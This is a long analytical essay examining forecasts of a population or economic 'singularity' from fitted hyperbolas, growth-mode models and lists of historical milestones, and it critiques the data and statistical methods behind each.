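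To narrow this down, Johansen and Sornette added waves to the curve. The waves get shorter as the singularity approaches, a pattern they had previously fitted to stock prices before crashes. This cut the average error by a factor of about four, but it also added three adjustable constants, and they themselves call the data set small. There were still two solutions, 2056 and 2079, and they preferred the earlier one because it fitted better.

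The ten-year margin comes from repeating the fit on eight versions of the data, most of them made by dropping a few points from one end or the other. Seven gave similar dates, and the exception was the version that stops in 1970, the only one that ends before growth began to slow. Because the versions share most of their points, their agreement shows that the date does not depend on any single estimate at either end, but it does not show that the curve is the right one.

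They found similar dates in world output and in share prices, including 2053 for the Dow Jones, and thought the agreement remarkable. For the Dow, however, they discarded most of the fits because the constants fell outside ranges they had set in advance, based largely on earlier crashes, and this selection makes the agreement less surprising.

They explained the slowdown by analogy with physics. Real systems never reach a mathematical singularity because friction and finite size smooth it out, so they argued that slower growth may be a sign that the transition has begun. They pointed out that growth peaked only 80 years before the predicted date, or 4 per cent of the period they studied. The weakness of this argument is that it lets both faster and slower growth count as evidence that a singularity is approaching.

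The curve itself no longer matches the world's population. With its published constants, the preferred fit gives more than 12 billion people for 2023, when there were 8.06 billion.

### Why the dates are so uncertain

The intervals around the two forecasts, 2021 to 2032 and 2042 to 2062, don't overlap, even though both come from fitting nearly the same curve to much the same history. Several faults in the method make such intervals too narrow.

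Much of the early data is guesswork. No one counted the world's population in Roman times, and Johansen and Sornette observe that the statistics for past centuries all come from some kind of statistical model. A researcher who fits a smooth curve to them is partly recovering the smooth curves that other researchers used to fill the gaps. The 1960 formula gives about 95 million people for the time of Christ. Johansen and Sornette put the figure at about 300 million, while Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues put it at a steady 200 million or so for more than five hundred years. A single estimate of 300 million would have pushed the average error of the 1960 fit well above 7 per cent, so the early figures that von Foerster used were probably much lower. The close fit over two thousand years, which made the paper famous, seems to have depended on those early figures.

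The errors in the 24 estimates are also correlated, but basic least squares assumes they are independent. If historians underestimate China's population for 1650, they probably underestimate it for 1750 too, and encyclopaedias tend to draw on the same few scholars. Von Foerster and his colleagues removed obvious copies, but not estimates that relied on the same methods. If the 24 estimates contain only as much information as six independent ones would, the true margins of error are twice as wide as the calculated ones.

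The most serious difficulty is that a higher power can offset a later date. On these curves the growth rate at any moment is k/(t₀ − t), the power divided by the time left. The 1960 fit has a power of 0.99 and 67 years left in 1960, which gives growth of about 1.5 per cent a year. A curve with a power of 1.9 and 128 years left has the same growth rate and, with a suitable K, the same population in 1960, but it becomes infinite in 2088 instead of 2027.

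Only the change in the growth rate can distinguish the two curves. In 1960 the growth rate would be rising by about 0.022 percentage points a year on the first curve and 0.012 on the second, a difference far too small to see in the historical estimates. When Johansen and Sornette fixed the date at 2030, 2040 and 2050, the best-fitting powers were 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. A Lithuanian web page, *End of the world in 2026?*, lets readers change the constants. One suggested setting, a date near 2100 with a power of 1.17, also looks reasonable by eye. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues add that the same problem is familiar in physics, where a fit to data far from a singularity can look excellent and still give badly wrong constants.

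Finally, the 1960 margin of error of ± 5.50 years applies only if population follows the hyperbola all the way to the singularity. It does not account for the main risk, that population would leave the hyperbola, and no amount of extra data from before 1960 would have reduced that risk.

### The population on a reciprocal plot

Victor Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, re-examined the 1960 claim with data from 10,000 BC to 2023. He plotted the reciprocal of population against time, which turns a plain hyperbola into a straight line that reaches zero at the singularity. Fitting a straight line fixes the power at 1, which removes the trade-off by assumption. The plot also makes any change in the trend before the last few decades easy to see.

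Yakovenko finds that the population grew exponentially until about 3000 BC, by a factor of about 2.7 every 2,800 years. Growth then rose gradually along a curve that would reach its singularity in the year 3130. In about 1693 the line on the plot abruptly becomes about four times steeper, and the new line reaches zero in 2030. If the population had continued along the slower curve, there would be about 0.8 billion people today.

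Nielsen argued that population growth contained no take-off, but Yakovenko, using the same kind of plot, finds a kink that marks a real discontinuity. The data on both sides of the kink are rough historical estimates, so its exact date is unreliable. But Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues, who combined several sources in a different way, also see a new pattern from the 1680s. If they are right, the record contains a break three centuries before the singularity inferred from the curve.

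Yakovenko attributes the break to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. In support, he shows that atmospheric carbon dioxide rose in proportion to population from 1700 to 2000. The relation is close, but any two quantities that rose sharply over those three centuries would look related on such a graph. The correlation doesn't show which drove the other, or whether something else drove both.

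He is less convincing when he dates the end of the hyperbola to about 2000, where the points visibly leave the line. With his constants, the pure hyperbola gives about 8.5 billion people for 1999, but there were 6 billion. The gap is hard to see on a reciprocal plot, where it takes up less than 3 per cent of the height between the 1700 point and zero.

Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues use a more sensitive test. On a hyperbola, one divided by the growth rate is also a straight line that reaches zero at the singularity. This test uses growth rather than the total, so a change shows up at once. They find that the line held from about 1680 to 1966 and pointed to 2026, very close to the date predicted in 1960, and that growth has slowed steadily since. But growth rates magnify every error in the totals. To get usable figures, they had to discard outlying estimates and smooth the rest into a set of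 206 points, and smoothing can make the line look straighter than it was. They also propose this pattern, a long acceleration that reverses before the singularity, as a model for the growth of artificial intelligence, but they fit no data on AI.

### A peak in 2030 or in the 2080s

Yakovenko does not expect an infinite population either. He changes the formula so that it never reaches zero on the reciprocal plot:

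1/N = √((t_s − t)² + τ²)/C

C is a constant, t_s is the singularity date of 2030, and τ is a cut-off of 32 years. Long before 2030, τ² is negligible and the formula reduces to the earlier hyperbola. Near 2030, τ² dominates, and the curve reaches a minimum and then rises. Because the plot is inverted, this minimum is a peak in population, which reaches 8.23 billion in 2030 and falls to 5.82 billion in 2062.

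The formula fits the recent slowdown well, but its extra constant is there for that purpose. The decline after 2030 follows from the shape Yakovenko chose, which is nearly a mirror image of the rise. The Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza had rounded off the same hyperbola differently, so that the yearly increase peaks at the singularity date and the population then levels off. Yakovenko rejects this because the increase had already peaked by about 2000, thirty years before the singularity date on Yakovenko's line. That is a good reason to drop Kapitza's formula, but it doesn't rule out many others, including those with a later peak or a slower decline.

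The UN expects world population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084, The News International reports. Demographers make such projections by tracking births and deaths separately by age and region, so their projections account for the number of young people who have yet to have children, which a curve fitted to population totals cannot do. Demographers have been wrong before, as the 1973 projection of 8.4 billion shows, and Yakovenko is right that the UN has recently been moving its projected peak earlier.

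A peak in 2030 would still require a very abrupt change. His curve allows the population to grow by only about 24 million a year from 8.06 billion in 2023 until 2030, compared with an average of 86 million a year between 1999 and 2023. The estimate of 8.3 billion for November 2026 is already slightly above his maximum, although the World Bank series he uses tends to be a little lower than the UN's. After the peak, the population would have to shrink by about 1.1 per cent a year for three decades, faster than it is growing now.

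Yakovenko says that a delay of a decade or two would be tiny on the scale of human history and would not alter his main findings. But it would be large on the timescale of his formula, which projects that the population will fall back to about 7 billion by 2050.

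## Curves fitted to world economic output

World population growth began to slow in the 1960s, but economic output can grow even when population doesn't. Gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, doubled between 2000 and 2019. So writers who wanted to know whether the long acceleration was over turned from population to output. Governments have compiled national accounts only since the twentieth century, so economic historians have had to reconstruct the earlier figures.

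### Output before anyone measured it

The British economic historian Angus Maddison produced the standard estimates of past world output, for the years 1, 1000 and 1500 and then at shorter intervals. In 1998 Brad De Long, an economic historian at Berkeley, extended the series back to one million BC. He had noticed that between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, income per person and population growth rose together, by about $1,165 of yearly income for each extra percentage point of population growth. He calculated ancient incomes by applying that ratio to estimates of ancient population growth.

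In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020), David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, doubts this step. The ratio comes from decades when incomes were rising above subsistence, but De Long applied it to millennia when incomes stayed close to subsistence. Maddison's own early figures, published later, show income per person falling from $467 to $453 over the first millennium, while De Long's method gives a rise from $404 to $494.

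Roodman built another series, in 1990 dollars. For 10,000 BC and earlier, he assumes everyone earned $400 a year, Maddison's figure for bare subsistence, so 4 million people produce $1.6 billion. He assumes income rose and fell with population between Maddison's early dates. As a result, average income in his series drops after the Black Death, although historians think the survivors in Europe became richer.

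In the series used in Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), population multiplies by about 110 between 10,000 BC and 1500, while income per person multiplies by less than 1.6. The output curve for this period is therefore little more than the population curve converted into dollars, and it can't serve as independent evidence of acceleration. It also inherits the errors in the population figures. Most of the ancient figures come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and Roodman quotes their remark that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often". He also cites a database that puts the uncertainty at 25 per cent either way for 1700, 75 per cent for AD 1 and 100 per cent for 10,000 BC.

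### Kremer's loop from people to ideas and back

In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, the economist Michael Kremer (1993) proposed a cause for the acceleration. His argument has two parts and can be simplified to a few lines of algebra.

Let N be the number of people and A the level of technology. Land is fixed, so crowding lowers income, and income per person is A/N^b for some positive b. When income rises above subsistence, more children survive and the population grows until crowding pushes income back down. In the long run income stays at subsistence, so A and N^b rise in proportion. The percentage growth rate of technology is then b times that of population.

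The other half concerns ideas. One farmer's use of a better plough design leaves the design just as available to everyone else, so a population twice as large has twice as many potential inventors and every invention serves all of them. Kremer took the growth rate of technology to be proportional to the number of people, say gN. Setting the two expressions for technology growth equal gives

growth rate of N = (g/b)N

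This is hyperbolic growth with a feedback exponent ε of 1, the curve that von Foerster had fitted in 1960.

Kremer tested the result on population estimates from one million BC onwards. He calculated the average yearly growth rate between successive estimates, then estimated how that rate depended on the population at the start of each interval. Roodman reports an exponent of 1.22 (standard error 0.11) for the data up to 1960, and 1.03 in another version. Roodman's own fit to population, which covers 10,000 BC to 2019 and therefore includes the recent slowdown, gives about half that. He also objects that Kremer's statistics treat the error in each interval as isolated, although a plague changes the base from which all later growth starts.

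Kremer's other test does not use ancient growth rates. At the end of the last ice age, melting ice sheets raised the seas, which separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. If more people produce more ideas, technology should have advanced faster in the larger regions. When Europeans reached the other three regions after 1492, the four regions' technology did rank in order of their size, from the Old World down to Tasmania, whose people had the simplest tools.

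Four regions would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in 24, so this is decent evidence that size matters. But a big landmass also has more plants and animals worth domesticating, which would produce the same ranking even if the number of inventors had no effect. A ranking also isn't enough to estimate the exponent. Roodman considered fitting his model to separate continents but gave up, partly because McEvedy and Jones offer only seven estimates for the Americas up to 1500.

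### Fewer children and the "cancelled" singularity

Kremer's loop works only as long as extra output leads to extra people. Above a certain income, people stopped having more children as they grew richer. The world average fell from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. A reader's comment on *Modeling the Human Trajectory* points out that Kremer knew about this pattern and adjusted his model for it. The same reader does not find it puzzling when a model of early growth stops working, because such models usually do.

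The blogger Scott Alexander made this break the subject of an essay, *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (Alexander, 2019). He plotted the time world output took to double. It fell for thousands of years along a fairly straight line that pointed to zero in the early twenty-first century, and around 1960 it stopped falling. His explanation is that industry learned to turn money into machines instead of people. A tractor can do the work of many farmhands but cannot invent anything, so the extra output no longer brought extra ideas. (He adds that AI could restart the loop if money could buy artificial researchers.)

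Roodman's figures roughly confirm the timing. Output grew by about 5 per cent a year in the 1960s, a rate that would double it in 14 years, and by 3 per cent a year in the 1980s, which would double it in 23 years.

Falling birth rates alone can't explain the slowdown, even though the two came at about the same time. Growth slowed in the 1970s, when children whom parents decided not to have in the 1960s would still have been at school. The population also kept rising, from 3 billion in 1960 to more than 8 billion now. The simple version of Kremer's model therefore wrongly implies that technology is now advancing more than two and a half times as fast as in 1960.

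The missing explanation may be that each new idea is harder to find than the last, which Alexander mentions in passing. A colleague of Roodman's works this out in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*. If ideas get harder to find, a population growing at a steady rate can only keep technology growing at a steady rate. Growth accelerates only when extra output also produces extra people. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) uses this combination to reconcile the acceleration of world output over 10,000 years with the constant growth rate of income per person in the leading economies over the last 150.

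### Roodman's single random process

Roodman wanted a model that allows for accidents such as plagues, wars and lucky inventions. He borrowed his mathematics from the pricing of stock options, and in this report's notation his equation is

dY = (sY^(1+ε) + δY) dt + σ√(Y · Y^(1+ε)) dW

Y is gross world product. The term with s is the feedback, and on its own it gives the growth equation used throughout. The term with δ allows for slow decay, as when people forget skills. The last term adds a random push at every instant, where dW is one tiny step of a random walk and σ sets the strength of the push. Each shock changes the size of the economy and, through the feedback, all later growth. Roodman chose this form for the random term because it makes the equation solvable, and he concedes that it may misrepresent how random history has been.

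In his preferred fit, to data from 10,000 BC to 2019, ε is 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05. Output becomes infinite in 2047 in the median case, plus or minus 16 years, and the probability that it never does is about 1 in 10^69. The margin and the probability both assume that the equation is right, as does the margin on the 1960 forecast. The 16 years reflect only the uncertainty in estimating the median date from the data.

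Reasonable changes to the data move the date a good deal. Adding three guesses for the period before 10,000 BC brings it forward to 2041. Using yearly instead of ten-yearly figures after 1950 pushes it back to 2073, and doing both gives 2060. Johansen and Sornette had earlier fixed the date at 2040, 2050 and 2060 in turn, and found that a curve fitted the logarithm of world output "quite satisfactorily" each time.

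Roodman's robustness checks give a more worrying result. When he stops his series in 2000, the median date for the predicted explosion is 2031. Adding the next 19 years of data moves the median 16 years later, so the predicted date is receding almost as fast as time passes. With De Long's figures, also stopped in 2000, the median date is 2022, which has passed.

The fitted equation implies that an economy the size of the world's in 2019 should grow by about 7 per cent a year, but it grew by about 3 per cent. On the median path, output in 2026 would be roughly two-thirds larger than in 2019. Actual growth has been far slower, and seven years at 3 per cent would add only 23 per cent.

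Roodman also tested how well the model predicts later data from earlier data. He fitted it only to the figures before a given date, simulated thousands of continuations, and checked where actual output fell among them. If the model were right, the actual values should be spread evenly across the simulated range. Instead, output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 per cent of the simulations, and the values for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, although by then the fit included the early Industrial Revolution. The four values since 1990 were all low in the range. The model thus underpredicted the largest acceleration in the record, then predicted further acceleration after growth had stopped accelerating.

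His more favourable result is that actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of simulations that start in 10,000 BC. But those simulations vary so widely that staying near the middle is weak evidence for the model. In a sample of twenty, one economy explodes by 3000 BC and others still have not done so by AD 5000. The fit also depends on when the data begin. With data from 10,000 BC, the model makes an eventual explosion almost certain from the outset, but with data from one million BC and yearly figures after 1950, it puts the chance of one ever happening at 2 per cent.

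Roodman does not believe output can become infinite. In one simulation he lets production use up natural resources, and the feedback that had driven output up then sends it to zero. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that it might explode or collapse. This is a fair warning, since a model with steady growth built in could not produce either outcome, but it is a much weaker claim than a forecast of when a singularity will occur.

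### Hanson's sequence of growth modes

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, describes the same history as a few long periods of ordinary exponential growth. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) uses De Long's figures from 10,000 BC onwards and two newer population estimates for earlier periods.

He began by adding up four exponentials. In such a sum the fastest-growing term starts out negligible and eventually dwarfs the others, so each mode gets its turn. The third term, with a doubling time of 58 years, matched no obvious way of life and seemed to be there only to smooth the Industrial Revolution. Hanson therefore tried a formula that combines an old mode x and a new mode y with adjustable sharpness:

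C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a = 1, this is the plain sum. A large a makes the switch to the faster mode abrupt, and an a close to zero makes it very slow.

| Mode | Doubling time, plain sum | Dominates from | Doubling time, adjustable formula | Dominates from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
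| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson preferred the adjustable version, in which a is 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for industry. With these values, the growth rate took about 2,400 years to go from 10% to 90% of the way from the hunting rate to the farming rate. The same part of the transition to industry takes about 430 years, and the world is still in the middle of it. Hanson takes this to mean that farmers competed with hunters for land, while industry and farming helped each other grow.

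The sum of four exponentials had an average error of 1.8 per cent, against 10 per cent for the best hyperbola, which went to infinity in 2004. The comparison somewhat favoured the exponentials, since their sum has eight adjustable constants and a hyperbola has at most three.

Some of the early data are also shaky. One of Hanson's two prehistoric estimates is half a million people in 750,000 BC. Roodman found that the area and density in the original 1984 paper multiply to 9.65 million, and its author, when asked, assumed he had made a mistake. The doubling time for hunters holds up fairly well, because the older figures Hanson discarded also give about 200,000 years. But it is based on a handful of guesses, which couldn't show a change of pace within those two million years.

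Hanson forecast the next mode by assuming that its growth rate would exceed industry's by the same factor as in past transitions. Each new mode had grown well over a hundred times faster than the one before. Dividing the 6.3-year doubling time by the three past ratios gives a world economy that doubles every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. He called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". But three ratios are very few, and one of them compares the growth of the human economy with the growth of animal brains over 550 million years.

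His forecast also changed from version to version. In June 1998, in a message titled *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he expected that within about fifty years the world economy would begin doubling every one month to four years. The May 2000 version shortened the doubling time to weeks, and the December 2000 version shortened it to days.

To date the next transition, he asked when industry would have multiplied output as often as earlier modes had. The preferred formula gave 1976 and 1996, both already past, and the plain sum gave 1963, 2032 and 2066. In *Flexible Law Wins*, a later post on his blog, he called the next transition overdue and estimated that past transitions had taken less than a quarter of the previous mode's doubling time, so the next might take about five years.

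Hanson's curve also overestimates recent growth, though by less than the hyperbola does. At the midpoint of a transition, his formula gives the average of the old and new growth rates, which works out at 5.5 per cent a year for 2020. Growth in Roodman's series was 3.7 per cent a year from 2000 to 2019. De Long's figures would put it perhaps 0.7 percentage points higher, because he allowed for improvements in the quality and variety of goods that ordinary statistics miss.

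### Smooth acceleration or a few jumps

Ben Garfinkel argued in *Does economic history point toward a singularity?* (2020) that the record can't settle which description is right. Growth is faster now than in antiquity, but one or two jumps could account for the increase, without any general tendency for growth to rise with the size of the economy. Growth rates calculated from Roodman's series show why this explanation is hard to dismiss.

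| Period | Output at start (billion 1990 dollars) | Average growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 1.6 | 0.005% |
| 5000–3000 BC | 2.0 | 0.05% |
| 3000–1000 BC | 5.9 | 0.07% |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 22 | 0.13% |
| AD 1–1000 | 78 | 0.04% |
| 1000–1500 | 120 | 0.17% |
| 1500–1700 | 274 | 0.19% |
| 1700–1820 | 397 | 0.5% |
| 1820–1870 | 741 | 0.8% |
| 1870–1913 | 1,128 | 2.1% |
| 1913–1950 | 2,767 | 1.8% |
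| 1950–1973 | 5,318 | 4.9% |
| 1973–2019 | 16,009 | 3.4% |

The growth rate rises about tenfold early on, while the economy hardly gets bigger. The rate then varies between 0.04 and 0.19 per cent a year for almost five thousand years, during which output multiplies by 67. After 1700 it rises more than twentyfold within three centuries. Growth did increase somewhat during the long middle period, which is consistent with smooth acceleration, but the increase is small compared with the errors in the data. The series puts the population at 168 million in AD 1 and 265 million in 1000. If there were 300 million people in AD 1, as in the figures that Johansen and Sornette used, the population shrank over the first millennium.

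Roodman replied in the comments on Garfinkel's post that Garfinkel had tested and rejected an exponent of exactly 1, when what matters is whether the exponent is above zero. He is right about the mathematics, because any positive exponent leads to a finite-time singularity, and his own estimate of 0.55 is well above zero. His paper also decisively rejects constant growth, but only in the form of a single exponential for the whole of history, which neither Hanson nor Garfinkel defends. Fitting one smooth curve through a sequence of jumps would also produce a positive exponent.

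Another reply, *A note on historical economic growth*, is by a writer who had used the accelerating pattern in a series of essays on why this century may be unusually important. He still thinks the data fit the pattern reasonably well, but he calls the fit ambiguous and is not very confident in it. The evidence does not seem to support a stronger claim.

Roodman also observes that the two descriptions are more alike than they seem. If each mode is a hundred times faster than the last and produces about the same number of doublings, the modes get shorter and shorter, and an endless series of them would also reach infinity at a finite date. The descriptions therefore differ on whether growth speeds up between the jumps.

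Recent work suggests that productivity grows more slowly than exponentially. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds that total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain, rises by a constant amount each year rather than a constant percentage. This corresponds to an exponent of −1 in the growth equation. Over the distant past, the paper finds periods of linear growth, with the yearly increase becoming larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) again finds in favour of constant amounts, across countries and periods, and reports that professional forecasts follow the same pattern.

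If this is right, the long acceleration in productivity came entirely from occasional breaks. That favours Garfinkel's jumps but not Hanson's exponential growth between them. The finding doesn't directly test either theory, because total output also depends on population and capital, and for most of history population growth accounted for nearly all the growth in output.

### The next century on each description

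Suppose that world output was growing at 3.5 per cent a year in 2020, close to the recent average. If the growth rate is proportional to output raised to the power 0.55, Roodman's exponent, output becomes infinite after 1/(0.55 × 0.035), or about 52 years. Roodman's own date is earlier because his fitted curve has the economy already growing at 7 per cent. If the world is instead in one of Hanson's growth modes, with the transition to industry complete, growth stays at 3.5 per cent until a new mode begins.

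| Year | Output, smooth acceleration | Growth | Output, same mode continues | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1 | 3.5% | 1 | 3.5% |
| 2040 | 2.4 | 5.7% | 2 | 3.5% |
| 2060 | 14 | 15% | 4.1 | 3.5% |
| 2070 | 390 | 93% | 5.8 | 3.5% |
| 2072 | infinite | – | 6.2 | 3.5% |
| 2120 | – | – | 33 | 3.5% |

The totals for 2040 are fairly close, but the growth rates differ much more. Smooth acceleration needs growth to reach 5.7 per cent by 2040, above the average for the boom of 1950 to 1973, so twenty more years of growth at 3.5 per cent would count against it. Those years would be almost no evidence for or against Hanson's forecast, since his next mode could still begin in 2041. At one doubling every two weeks, that mode would multiply output about 67 million times in its first full year.

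Any warning of a new growth mode would have to come from individual sectors of the economy. Hanson supposes that a new mode grows at its own speed while it is still too small to affect total output. His example is scientific journals, whose number was already doubling every 15 years around 1750, when world output took about a century to double. A sector that made up a millionth of world output (some $74 million a year in 2019) and doubled every two weeks would match the rest of the economy in about 40 weeks. But Hanson also notes that sectors often grow much faster than the economy around them, and that almost all of them slow down once the economy's size limits them.

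## Lists of milestones that arrive ever faster

Estimates of population and output go back at most about a million years. Some writers have looked for the same acceleration over billions of years by listing great events, from the origin of life to the Internet. This method needs only dates, not estimates of quantities such as population or output.

### From a list to a straight line

For each event, the forecaster notes how long ago it happened and how many years passed before the next event on the list, then plots the second number against the first on logarithmic axes.

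Four events that happened 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago are separated by gaps of 9,000, 900 and 90 years. Each time the age falls by a factor of ten, so does the gap, so the points lie on a straight line with a slope of one when gap is plotted against age on logarithmic axes. Each gap is nine-tenths of the time from the earlier event to the present. If the pattern continued, the next gaps would be 9 years, then 0.9, then 0.09, and infinitely many events would have to happen before today.

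Kurzweil's best-known chart of milestones, "Countdown to Singularity", appeared in his 2005 book. It starts with the origin of life, which came two billion years before the next event, and ends with the personal computer, which came 14 years before the World Wide Web. A second chart combines fifteen lists from different sources, including the astronomer Carl Sagan and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and its points scatter around much the same line. A third uses a set of milestones by Theodore Modis, a physicist who works as a forecaster.

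Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, gathered 302 dates from thirteen lists and grouped them into 28 "canonical" milestones, from the Big Bang to the Internet. Kurzweil's fifteen lists are largely the ones Modis had collected, and two are Modis's own, so the second and third charts rest on nearly the same evidence.

Modis reports that only two of the thirteen lists, Sagan's and his own, covered the twentieth century, and that the calendar format of Sagan's list made its recent dates unreliable. The latest milestones, which matter most for dating a singularity, therefore depend mainly on Modis's judgement.

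His grouping also straightens the line. He sorted the dates into time buckets that widen steadily towards the past, and chose the widths so that each bucket contained one cluster. Milestones from such buckets will be fairly evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, largely regardless of what the events are.

### Korotayev's fits

Alexander Panov, a physicist in Moscow, compiled a separate sequence of 20 "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991. He plotted one divided by the gap between successive revolutions, which gives the number of revolutions per year. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, did the same for Modis's milestones and fitted a curve to each list, choosing the singularity date that gave the best fit. In the table, x is the number of years left until that date, and R² is the share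 of the variation the curve accounts for.

| List | Milestones per year | Singularity | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modis | 2.054/x^1.003 | 2029 | 0.9989 |
| Panov | 1.886/x^1.01 | 2027 | 0.9991 |

Both curves are almost exact hyperbolas. The rate is about 2/x, where x is the remaining time, so each milestone arrives when roughly half of that time has passed.

Korotayev stresses that the two men worked without knowing of each other and shared no sources. Of Panov's 30 references, 18 are works by Russian scientists published in Russia. The lists agree closely on both name and date for only one event, the origin of life. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, they hardly resemble each other. Korotayev had doubted both lists and still has many complaints about their events and dates, but the match between the curves persuaded him that a real law lies behind them. He repeated the argument in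 *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (2025).

If two lists disagree about what happened and when, yet give the same curve, the curve may reflect how people make lists much more than the events themselves. A high R² is also easy to get here, because the dates span more than nine factors of ten and a large error in any one gap barely changes it. For example, Modis's list has 1.6 million years between the first stone tools and *Homo sapiens*, while the fitted curve gives 1.1 million. If you scattered 27 events at random over the same span, with the same average number in each factor of ten, a straight line through their gaps would still have an R² of about 0.97.

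The singularity dates are much less certain than the fits suggest. A shift of 30 years makes no difference to an event 10,000 years ago, so only the last few milestones can determine the singularity date. Korotayev's formula, applied separately to each of the last three gaps in Modis's list, puts the singularity in 2032, 2003 and 2042. Small errors in recent dates therefore matter. Korotayev suspects that Modis counted some dates back from a few years before 2000 and never adjusted them. Bellina and colleagues reuse the list with dates counted back from 2020 but leave modern physics at "100 years", which moves it from 1900 to 1920.

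Nazaretyan (2017), in *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, claims that Australian, Russian and American researchers independently calculated that a turning point will come near the middle of this century. Korotayev, who is sympathetic to the idea of a common law, points out that neither the Australian, Graeme Snooks, nor Kurzweil had fitted a curve to get a date, and that Panov's own calculation gave 2004. Another calculation from Panov's list gave 2027.

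Korotayev also points out that the 1960 population curve has almost the same power and date. He cites a calculation by Alexey Fomin that population grew by a factor of about 2.8 between one human revolution and the next, while the gaps shrank by a similar factor. Kremer's loop between people and ideas could explain that, but not why the gaps between early plants, dinosaurs and apes follow the same curve, since people did not yet exist.

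### A chronicler with a fading memory

Steady change can produce the same straight line. Suppose one event has happened every year for 10,000 years, all of them equally important. A chronicler with room for only four picks one from the last ten years, one from the 90 years before that, one from the 900 before that, and one from the 9,000 before that. If his choices lie 5, 50, 500 and 5,000 years back, the gaps between them are 4,500, 450 and 45 years, and the line has a slope of one.

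The gaps between milestones in this history shrink because the chronicler recorded recent times in finer detail, not because anything accelerated. He measured every age from his own day, so the gaps reach zero on the day he writes. A chronicler with the same habits would find a singularity in his own year, whether he wrote in 1500 or 2300.

The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber drew up his own list, which converges around 2040, but he also questioned it. In *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), he suggests that people and history books may give equal space to exponentially longer stretches of the past, which would explain why there have always been prophets who think the end is near. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, he imagines a historian in 1525. Printing had reached the West around 1444, Columbus had reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation had begun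 24 years after that. If the gaps kept halving, they would converge on a singularity in 1540.

Schmidhuber also notes that the historians behind Kurzweil's charts are all contemporaries. This weakens the defence that many lists agree. Agreement among a dozen authors shows that the pattern is not one person's whim, but they all looked back from about the same date and could share the same bias. Lists drawn up in 1600 or 1800 would be a better test, because if those also converged near 2029, fading memory could not be the explanation. The one early example in this history fits the fading-memory explanation, since Henry Adams, writing in 1909, expected thought to reach its limit in 1921, only twelve years later.

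Fading memory probably doesn't explain all of the acceleration. Population and output grew faster after 1700 than before, and that evidence doesn't depend on anyone's choice of great events. But it covers only the last part of a chart that begins billions of years ago.

### Kelly's objection

In 2005 Kevin Drum, a blogger at the *Washington Monthly*, noticed that Kurzweil's countdown chart stopped about 30 years before the present. He extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart.

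The technology writer Kevin Kelly built on this in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on his blog, The Technium. He argued that the singularity is an illusion that moves with the observer, because any chart with two logarithmic axes will show one at time zero, which is always the present. Kelly wrote that if Benjamin Franklin (who in fact died in 1790) had drawn the chart in 1800, it would have put the singularity in 1800.

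A straight line on this kind of chart represents a hyperbola, which has a special date, whereas Kelly treats the trend as an exponential, which has none. Suppose that milestones had been converging on 2029 and that each gap was half of the time remaining. For someone charting them in 1800, 229 years before that date, the most recent gaps would have levelled off at a little over a century, and the line would have bent visibly. The chart would run straight to 1800 only if it were filled with events of the 1780s and 1790s that later historians dropped. Kelly's objection therefore works against these charts, but only in combination with the point about memory.

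Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, calls Drum's extension of the line "utterly invalid". He argues that a logarithmic time axis that counts back from the present cannot show the future, and that the charts show only that change has accelerated in the past. He bases his forecast instead on charts with ordinary time axes, such as those for the price of computing. He adds that smooth growth can still transform the world. When the early Internet grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared, but an equally smooth rise from 10 million to 80 million had profound effects.

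This answers Drum's objection, but it requires admitting that the countdown chart can't supply a date. It does not answer the objection about memory, because fading memory would also make past milestones seem to arrive ever faster.

When Kelly republished the essay in early 2026, a reader objected that a society changing smoothly can still reach a threshold where its rules change abruptly, as cooling water does when it freezes. In what appears to be his reply, Kelly agreed that such a change could come any day. His argument removes one reason to expect an abrupt change but is not evidence against one.

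### Why Modis sees a peak

Modis uses the data behind Kurzweil's third chart to argue that change is about to slow down. He defines a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. If all his milestones are equally important, the complexity each one adds is inversely proportional to that time. He plots the added complexity against the milestone's number in the list instead of its date.

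An exponential on that plot means that each gap between milestones is a fixed fraction of the one before, here about 0.47. Such gaps add up to a finite total in calendar time, so what Modis calls exponential is what Korotayev calls hyperbolic. Modis compared the exponential with the bell-shaped curve of a logistic process's growth rate, which rises like an exponential and then falls. He gave the bell curve, which peaked around 1990, a confidence level of 70 per cent, against 30 per cent for the exponential.

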